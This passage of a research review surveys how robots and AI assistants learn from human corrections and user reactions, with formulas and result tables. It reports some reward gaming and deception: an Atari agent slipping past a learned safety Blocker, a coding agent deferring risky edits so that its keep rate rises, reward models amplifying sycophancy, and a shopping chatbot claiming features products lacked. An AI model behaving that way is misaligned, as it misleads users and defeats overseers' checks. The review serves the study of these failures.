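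| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49%. However, ThriftyDAgger kept the human in control for twice as many steps as HG-DAgger, so its policy also had more human data to learn from. By the burden formula, it burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger if a switch of control takes more than about 8 steps, and less than HG-DAgger if a switch takes more than about 38. The formula doesn't count the monitoring that HG-DAgger requires, and the human effort figures cover only successful attempts.

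Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With the three methods in which the robot asks for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game.

| Method | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game | not given |
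| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 steps |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 steps |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 steps |

People who only watched the robots completed no more tasks than people who played cards and waited for LazyDAgger's requests. Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that three robots were hard to monitor at once and that SafeDAgger interrupted too often. Each session lasted only 350 steps, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

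People also differ in how they watch several robots. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that records where an operator looks and then prompts them to explain what drew their gaze each time. Gaze patterns varied between participants, so a movement or signal that catches one operator's attention may not catch another's.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

When several robots need help at once, someone or something has to choose which goes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this choice for $N$ robots that share one policy and a smaller number $M$ of people. They measure success by the return on human effort:

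$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1+\text{total time people spend helping}}\right]$$

Their experiments gave a reward of 1 per completed task and counted human time in units of 100 steps. If 100 robots with 10 helpers completed 5,000 tasks using 50,000 steps of help, the result would be $0.1\times5000/501\approx1.0$. Completing the same tasks with half the help would give about 2.0. Time spent waiting for a request counts as zero, so the measure is appropriate when helpers have other work to do, but it overstates the return on human time when ten people have to stay at their screens.

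Hoque and colleagues' best rule sent people first to robots that were stuck and needed a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar states, and then to robots likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, the rule left out stuck robots, because the policy learns from people steering working robots but not from resets. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this rule achieved a return on human effort up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The advantage was smaller when a robot hand had to turn a cube. They suspect this task was so hard that prompt resets mostly gave the robots more chances to drop the cube.

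The ten supervisors were trained programs. When two real people helped four robot arms push cubes to a target, the same rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A network trained on such choices is uncertain even where any choice would do, which triggers unnecessary requests for help. The model behind the rule also assumes that people move between robots instantly and always know what is going on, so it omits the switching cost that ThriftyDAgger's formula includes.

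### Asking only when learning stalls

Later systems decide when to ask for help based on progress instead of novelty. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose SPARQ, which asks for a corrective action when performance worsens by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one. Similarly, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to intervene after progress has stopped or reversed.

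They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a simulated adviser:

| When the robot asked | Success | Share of question budget used | Return after charging for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as a method that always asked, but so did a method that asked at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was easy enough for advice to help at almost any moment, and that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly over time. The experiment therefore shows that this robot needed few answers, but it does not show that SPARQ timed its questions well.

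### Handing most takeovers to a learned agent

Other systems reduce human work by automating the takeover. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent to HIL-SERL that detects when progress stalls and moves the robot back to a promising position.

The agent relies on a value model that estimates how far the task has got, from 0 to 1. In recorded successes, the target value rises evenly from the first step to the last, and in failures it stays at 0. With $V_t$ for the value at step $t$ and $\Delta V_t$ for its latest change, the risk score is

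$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,\bigl(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\bigr)$$

The score is positive when recent progress has been slower than 0.005 per step. For example, it is about 0.02 if the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, and about −0.02 if the value has just risen to 0.3 by 0.01 per step. A small network estimates this score, and the agent takes over when the estimate is positive. The agent then searches a memory of 120 to 240 past recoveries for a similar situation, uses the better state that followed as its goal, and makes up to eight movements towards it.

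On five real tasks, people controlled 34.3% of training steps with ordinary HIL-SERL and 14.6% with the added agent, and their share fell on every task. Success after training was 81% without the agent and 88% with it, but with 20 tests per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The later *UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns alongside the policy. The scheduler can let the policy continue, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a program that combines basic movements such as gripping and holding. Each use of help reduces the scheduler's reward. The system also regularly runs the policy without help, for longer periods if it performs well, so that the scheduler can detect when help is no longer necessary.

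| Method | Success after training | Human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL (recovery based on one demonstration) | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With UniIntervene++, a person or an automated helper still controlled 56% of training steps on average. On a ring-transfer task, the policy's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved. Removing the programmed movements reduced final success to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried it. Some of the human effort has probably moved from takeovers to preparing those programs and the object tracking they need. The intervention rate doesn't count that work or the time of the person who stands by to stop the robot in an emergency.

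The two studies also show how much intervention rates can vary. In both, the same group used HIL-SERL to train the same model of arm to wipe a whiteboard, but people controlled 30.5% of steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. Differences in the set-up or the operators' habits can evidently change the rate as much as a new algorithm does.

### What is lost when a model replaces the person

UniIntervene's agent learns when to step in from declines, plateaus and sudden drops that fixed rules find in the value model's output, not from human judgement. A person might stop a robot that scrapes the circuit board while quickly inserting a memory card. But if the recorded successes include similar scraping, the value keeps rising and the agent does nothing. The agent can only reuse past experience, so it can't supply the new information that the person's objection would add to the log.

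Deng and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable for failures missing from the memory, and that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. But automation leaves those people with long periods in which nothing happens, and vigilance declines during such periods.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had earlier tried to automate the safety role too, in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe". A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions and then permanently replaced the person. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, or shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and in Pong it also worked for agents it had not trained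 with, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

It failed in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat that level and collect more points than the second level would give a beginner. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not detect the danger there. The final version reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

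Replacing the Blocker with a large penalty for each catastrophe did not work either. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to visit it again to relearn. A Blocker that stays in place prevents such relapses, which is an advantage over a human who leaves when training ends.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

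$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already so careful would take 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year. Better learning algorithms have changed the number of frames that agents need since 2017, but not the reason for the increase, which is that a safer agent provides fewer examples of danger per hour.

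### How sparse feedback fails

Some errors never occur while anyone is watching. If a mistake happens in one episode out of 1,000, a supervised session of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of not containing it, in which case the algorithm gets no correction to learn from. Asking for help in unfamiliar states only partly helps, because the copies of a policy can all make the same mistake and so show no disagreement. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, which lowers $\rho$. SHaRe-RL's operators provoke rare failures for a similar reason. Both approaches require a setting where failures are tolerable.

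The learner may also mistake silence for approval. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in an afternoon. An alert supervisor corrects 90 of them, and a tired one corrects 50. The number of interventions falls by 44% although the robot has not improved, and a method that treats silence as approval now accepts 50 mistakes instead of 10. Researchers can't tell a tiring supervisor from an improving policy by the log alone, so they need to test the policy separately. Silence is even weaker evidence of approval when the robot decides when to ask for help, because the supervisor may not have been watching. ThriftyDAgger avoids treating silence as approval by training its policy only on steps under human control. It uses the robot's own steps only to estimate risk.

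A learner can also overfit to the few corrections it has. With Sirius's weighting, if a log of 30,000 steps contained a single takeover of 30 steps, each of those steps would count about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The policy might then learn irrelevant details of that takeover, such as the lighting or the side from which the supervisor approached. The Road Runner Blocker failed in a similar way, presumably because the top of the screen looked different from its training examples.

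Mistakes in the labels also matter more when feedback is sparse. When Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting label errors in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Checking existing corrections can therefore be a better use of a supervisor's time than collecting more. Language-model assistants can also lose what they learned from sparse feedback, as a later section describes.

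The robots of Yu and colleagues keep improving after corrections stop. The policy then continues to train on the human-controlled segments collected earlier, along with demonstrations and new attempts it makes alone. The new information comes from whether each attempt succeeded. For folding laundry or assembling a box, a person can judge that at the end without watching the whole attempt. A success signal cannot replace corrections about how the robot should do the task, such as keeping its arm away from people, unless the definition of success includes those requirements.

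## Learning from the reactions of an assistant's users

People who use a chat assistant or coding tool correct it without being hired to supervise it. They accept a suggested line of code or type over it, complain, rephrase the request or give up. The conversation or open file is the state, the model's output is the action, and the user's reaction is the correction. A robot's supervisor takes over to improve the robot, but a user who deletes a suggestion usually just wants it out of the file, so the developer has to work out what the deletion implies about the model.

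Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, estimated how common such reactions are. They had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public dataset of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, users tried again with clarification or feedback. They repeated the request unchanged in 5% and expressed praise in only 1.25%. TAMER's trainers praised more than they criticised, but satisfied chat users mostly move on to their next request. Users who have given up also move on, so the two are often hard to tell apart in a log.

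### A reward for staying silent

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first built a loop of this kind for its Tab model, which predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how a reward can teach this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

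Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is then 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns the model 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by staying silent in the second case. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code.

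A simpler solution is to hide unpromising suggestions with a separate filter, as Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot appears to have done in 2022. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions to also determine when to make none, so it can use everything it has learned about code to do so.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the reduction was almost entirely in suggestions that users rejected. The figures don't show whether programmers got more done.

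### Why the data must be fresh

Tab learns by policy gradient. The update has the same form as COACH's, with the reward $R$ in place of the trainer's verdict:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

The average must use actions that the current policy chose. Suppose the model can make suggestion A or suggestion B at the same point in a program. Users accept A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.35. An old version of the model chose A in 90 of 100 cases, and the current version chooses each half the time. In the old data, the rewards for A add up to $90\times0.15=13.5$ and those for B to only $10\times0.35=3.5$, so the update makes A more likely although B is better. In 100 cases from the current version, the totals are 7.5 for A and 17.5 for B, so the update favours B.

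Developers can reweight old data to correct for this if they know how likely the old model was to make each suggestion, but rare suggestions then get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy. The peg robot avoids the problem by using an off-policy critic. For Tab, Cursor collects new data after every update. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

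### A new coding agent every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Composer learns mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, which fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues found about simulated robot supervisors. They therefore add training on real users:

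1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users.
2. The editor records how people react, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions.
3. A data pipeline converts the reactions into rewards.
4. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become significantly worse.
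6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and users start reacting to it.

One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version of the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues write that even then, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. Data from earlier versions would make learning harder and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

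Cursor ran an A/B test of the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits had persisted before, about 82% would persist afterward.

Cursor published no sample sizes or error margins with these results, and did not say how long an edit had to last. In a separate account of its testing, Cursor defines a "Keep Rate" as the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Code can remain because it is right or because nobody has checked it. The rate can also rise if the agent attempts only safe edits, and Composer at one point learned to put off risky ones, as a later section describes. Fewer complaints may mean better work, but some users give up politely, a problem that *Learning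 through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies.

These measures also resemble the reactions that training rewards. They show that training changed users' behaviour as intended, but an independent test, such as counting bugs found months later, would be stronger evidence that the code improved. Cursor reported no comparison with a version that received the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the gain from using real reactions is unknown.

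Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so people will judge a complete result every few hours. Such a judgment shows more clearly whether the task succeeded, but gives less indication of which step went wrong.

### Learning from the code that people keep

A rejected suggestion shows only that the model was wrong, but what the user types instead shows a better answer, much as a takeover does. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to train the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats the text now between those two pieces as the answer the model should have given. A second language model cuts this down to the part that was useful at the time,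 and automatic checks remove faulty code and passwords.

Some examples have an empty answer, which teaches the model to stay silent. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. With a larger share, the model made too few suggestions.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In a version for outside users, acceptance was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated improvements in how they extracted, cleaned and mixed the data. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples, so these results don't show a model improving month by month as corrections arrive.

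This method imitates users' corrections, so like every such method it can learn from bad ones. Dong and colleagues warn that the code someone keeps may be a temporary workaround. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to AI-written documentation, also cautions against treating every edit as correct. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses both imitation and an alternative, which is to rank the edited text above the original. Ranking assumes only that the edit was an improvement, which is also what OHP-RL assumes about a robot supervisor's takeovers.

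### Turning a complaint into a better answer

Chat users seldom edit an answer themselves. They describe what is wrong and let the assistant try again. Jin and colleagues' method, RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), turns such a message into a pair of answers. The model reads its original answer and the user's feedback, then writes a revision. If the user asked for statistics, for example, the revision should include them. Training then maximises

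$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y^+$ the revision and $y^-$ the original answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket is positive when training has raised the probability of the revision by a larger factor than that of the original. The last ingredient, $p$, is a short description of the user's preferences that a language model writes from their earlier conversations.

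Many requests have no follow-up to learn from. For these, RLHI generates 64 answers and has a reward model score them using the user's description. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used OpenAI's o3 as a judge to compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations from 100 users, and gave o3 a summary of each user's past preferences.

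| Training | Wins overall | Wins on fit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| Reward model that ignores the user | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Reward model that reads the user's description | 51.3% | 61.0% |

Most of the overall gain came from rewriting without users' feedback, which raised the win rate by 13.8 points. Using the feedback added another 5.7. Information about the user made the largest difference to how well answers suited that person. In a smaller test, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

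The feedback also needed heavy filtering. RLHI discards a revision if a reward model scores it below the original, and then removes other low-quality examples. In a test of the rewriting method, filtered data raised the overall win rate by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 points for unfiltered data. The reward model therefore determines much of what the assistant learns from its users, and any bias it has will affect which complaints are used in training.

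The experiment also used old conversations rather than a live loop. Jin and colleagues trained on these conversations after replacing ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint may concern a fault that the new answer does not have. They expect large further gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but did not test one.

### What the model would have said

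Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a revised answer or a reward model. They compare the probability of the model's answer before and after the model sees the user's reply. Let $p_i^{\text{before}}$ and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ be these two probabilities for the answer's $i$-th token, given the conversation and the earlier part of the answer. The token's score is

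$$A_i=\log p_i^{\text{after}}-\log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

The score is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. It then takes the place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

The model learns to give the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's reply. This is called self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student.

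In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. The training program adds this objection to the prompt as a future message, and the model scores its old answer again. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

| Part of the answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
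|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.91 | +0.26 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The update strongly discourages the comma, so next time the model is more likely to stop after YES. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have made the correct YES less likely too. If the user had changed the subject, the scores would have been close to zero, because an unrelated message hardly alters what the model would have written.

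Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between these scores and the user's satisfaction. They assume that users favour replies that lead to more rewarding conversations and that the model updates on a reply by Bayes' rule. An answer's average score then equals its value to the user minus a normalising term, but that term depends on the answer. If the user would value every possible continuation at 5 after one answer and at 1 after another, both answers score zero. The derivation therefore does not show that training favours the answer the user likes more, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

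For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a small subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers over reference answers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. ArenaHard contains difficult prompts that cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

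| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Apart from one large gain on AlpacaEval, the changes are small. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. The training was off-policy because ChatGPT models had written the logged answers, and this may have weakened the results.

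The method adapted quickly to individual users in live simulations. One simulated user wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 replies, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 replies, the model adapted to the new preference. However, the same language model played both the user and the judge, and it commented only on style.

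A later test of the method on real logs had the opposite result. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied it to 15,000 interactions derived from WildChat, and Qwen3-8B's score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval. They were testing it as a rival to their own method, and they used different data and trained a small add-on to the network. As with HIL-SERL, the method may depend on details that its developers handled better. Its benefit on real conversations is still uncertain.

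Developers have nevertheless begun to use the same comparison elsewhere. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist. The training program inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, then moves the model's original probabilities towards those it has with the reminder. These hints come from the developer instead of a user, and Cursor gives no separate result for the technique. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns from live use, extracting a verdict and a hint from what follows each action. A separate server does this work so the agent can keep answering.

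### How far a correction should reach

A user who asks for kilometres may be correcting a mistake, stating a lasting preference or describing what one task needs. If the developer trains everyone's assistant on the request, people who use miles may get kilometres too. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* allows for this problem in its theory, since later users can differ from those whose edits trained the model. Hindsight self-distillation has no separate step for deciding how widely a change should apply.

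Li and colleagues' method, published in August 2026 and called SLIFT, adds such a step. A language model first splits the user's message into separate points. It then compares each point with the original request $x$. If $\mathcal V(x)$ is the set of answers that fully satisfy the request, there are three cases:

- A point is a "Fix" if every answer in $\mathcal V(x)$ has the property it asks for. Factual corrections and length limits in the original request belong here.
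- It is a "Spec" if some of those answers have the property and others do not. An example is a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy.
- It is "Null" if it is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something new, such as an unrelated poem.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to an otherwise frozen model, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist writes the first draft of every answer. It learns only from Fixes, using hindsight self-distillation with an extra term that keeps it close to the original model. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the draft, then either leaves the draft alone or proposes a specific change, which the Generalist makes. Null points have no effect on training.

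By this classification, 19% of the points in the real conversations were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. A method that trains on whole messages therefore risks turning many occasional wishes into default behaviour. On the logs where hindsight self-distillation had lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, SLIFT raised AlpacaEval from 44.5 to 47.7 and IFEval from 82.6 to 86.4. Imitating revised answers and training on preference pairs both left the model slightly worse than before.

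In experiments with a second model, Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval fell from 66.4 to 64.6 when the Generalist learned from both Fixes and Specs, without a separate Specialist. Training the Specialist only on cases that called for a change caused a larger loss. IFEval fell from 69.7 to 57.6, well below the untrained model's 65.9, probably because the Specialist made unnecessary changes to answers that already followed the instructions.

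Real users also gave usable feedback less often than simulated ones. In 50.4% of tasks with real users, a judge model found reactions that were relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and were specific enough to act on, compared with 97.0% of tasks with a simulated user. Results from simulated users, including the fast adaptation to a preferred style, are therefore likely to overstate what a live assistant would learn from the same number of replies.

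SLIFT distinguishes between what every good answer needs and what suits certain tasks, but not between users. Its Specialist receives only the request and the draft, so it can learn to use kilometres for a road trip in France but not for a particular user who prefers them. RLHI's written description of the user could include that preference. A system might combine the two, training Fixes into the shared model and storing personal preferences as text. The user could then read a stored preference and delete it, which is much harder once it has been trained into the weights.

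## What systematically biased feedback teaches

If users' reactions err in the same direction, they can train an assistant badly even after a developer discards vague complaints and sorts the rest carefully. People thank an assistant that has failed them because they are polite or don't know it failed. They also tend to like answers that agree with them. Users who respond may want different things than users who don't.

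### Why more feedback does not remove a bias

Suppose an assistant can either correct a user's mistake or agree with it, and correcting it is better. Careless raters who choose the correction 60% of the time give noisy feedback, but a developer can reduce the noise by adding more raters. The majority choice is right 75% of the time with 11 raters and 98% of the time with 101.

If the raters like being agreed with and choose the correction only 40% of the time, their feedback is biased. The same three probabilities are then 0.40, 0.25 and 0.02, so each additional rater makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Comparing raters won't reveal this bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can shift all raters' judgments the same way, and when that happens their agreement is weak evidence of quality. A robot's human supervisor who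 always pushes harder on a jammed peg is biased in the same sense.

Filtering the feedback helps less than one might expect. Imagine an agent that succeeds at 20% of its tasks and trains only on attempts that a program, reading users' reactions, accepts as good. The program accepts 30% of successes and only 3% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 60 of the 200 successes and 24 of the 800 failures, so 29% of the lessons are still failures. With success rate $s$ and acceptance rates $a$ for successes and $b$ for failures, the share of failed lessons is

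$$\frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

Ten thousand attempts would give ten times as many lessons, but the same share of them would be failures. That share rises as the agent gets worse, from 9% when it succeeds half the time to 66% when it succeeds 5% of the time.

### A liking for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how a liking for agreement passes from raters into a model. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. A standard reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward that fits unlimited data best is higher for agreement by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Training then moves the model towards

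$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is how hard the training pursues reward. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with a false claim in 20% of its answers would do so in 27% at $\beta=1$, 65% at $\beta=5$ and 94% at $\beta=10$. A mild preference among raters has become almost constant behaviour.

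This doesn't happen on every question. If a model never agrees with a claim before training, there are no agreeing answers for training to amplify. Strong objections also count for more than mild preferences, because the reward depends on log-odds. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60\approx-0.09$, which slightly favours correction, at least while $\beta$ is small.

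Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the model more sycophantic on those prompts, but less sycophantic on the others, where the reward favoured correction.

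Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but the asker is also the judge whenever an assistant learns from its own users.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this account might suggest. The researchers used a language model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets validated the user's claim. Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

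| Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer (HH-RLHF) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Users of an open comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user is right. When the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter, whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are. Training on feedback from the comparison site would teach a model to validate such claims, while training on feedback from the five-country panel would teach it, very slightly, to resist them, so neither group's feedback can substitute for the other's. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so the gap can't be attributed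 to the people alone.

### Satisfied users who cannot see the outcome

A person can give honest, careful feedback and still be wrong about what the assistant did. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on feedback from a simulated customer right after each conversation. The chatbot knew the products' features, but the customer did not. Models trained this way learned to claim features that products lacked, such as 8K resolution.

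Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to test this chatbot and another, described below. At the end of the conversation, people who used the first one rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, based on how good the purchase sounded. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% of them chose to return the product, which was the study's measure of regret.

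When users rate a conversation, they can report only the harm they have noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Serious potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Conversations with the potential for any of these distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted, but not when users had come to hold false beliefs, which most of them continued to believe.

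### A model that learns from its users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026, Kongsilp tested the effects of such errors as they accumulate. Each day a small language model attempted 30 tasks, and each night the program trained an add-on to the model's network on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs of this loop, each lasting between 14 days and a year, and mainly changed the judge between runs.

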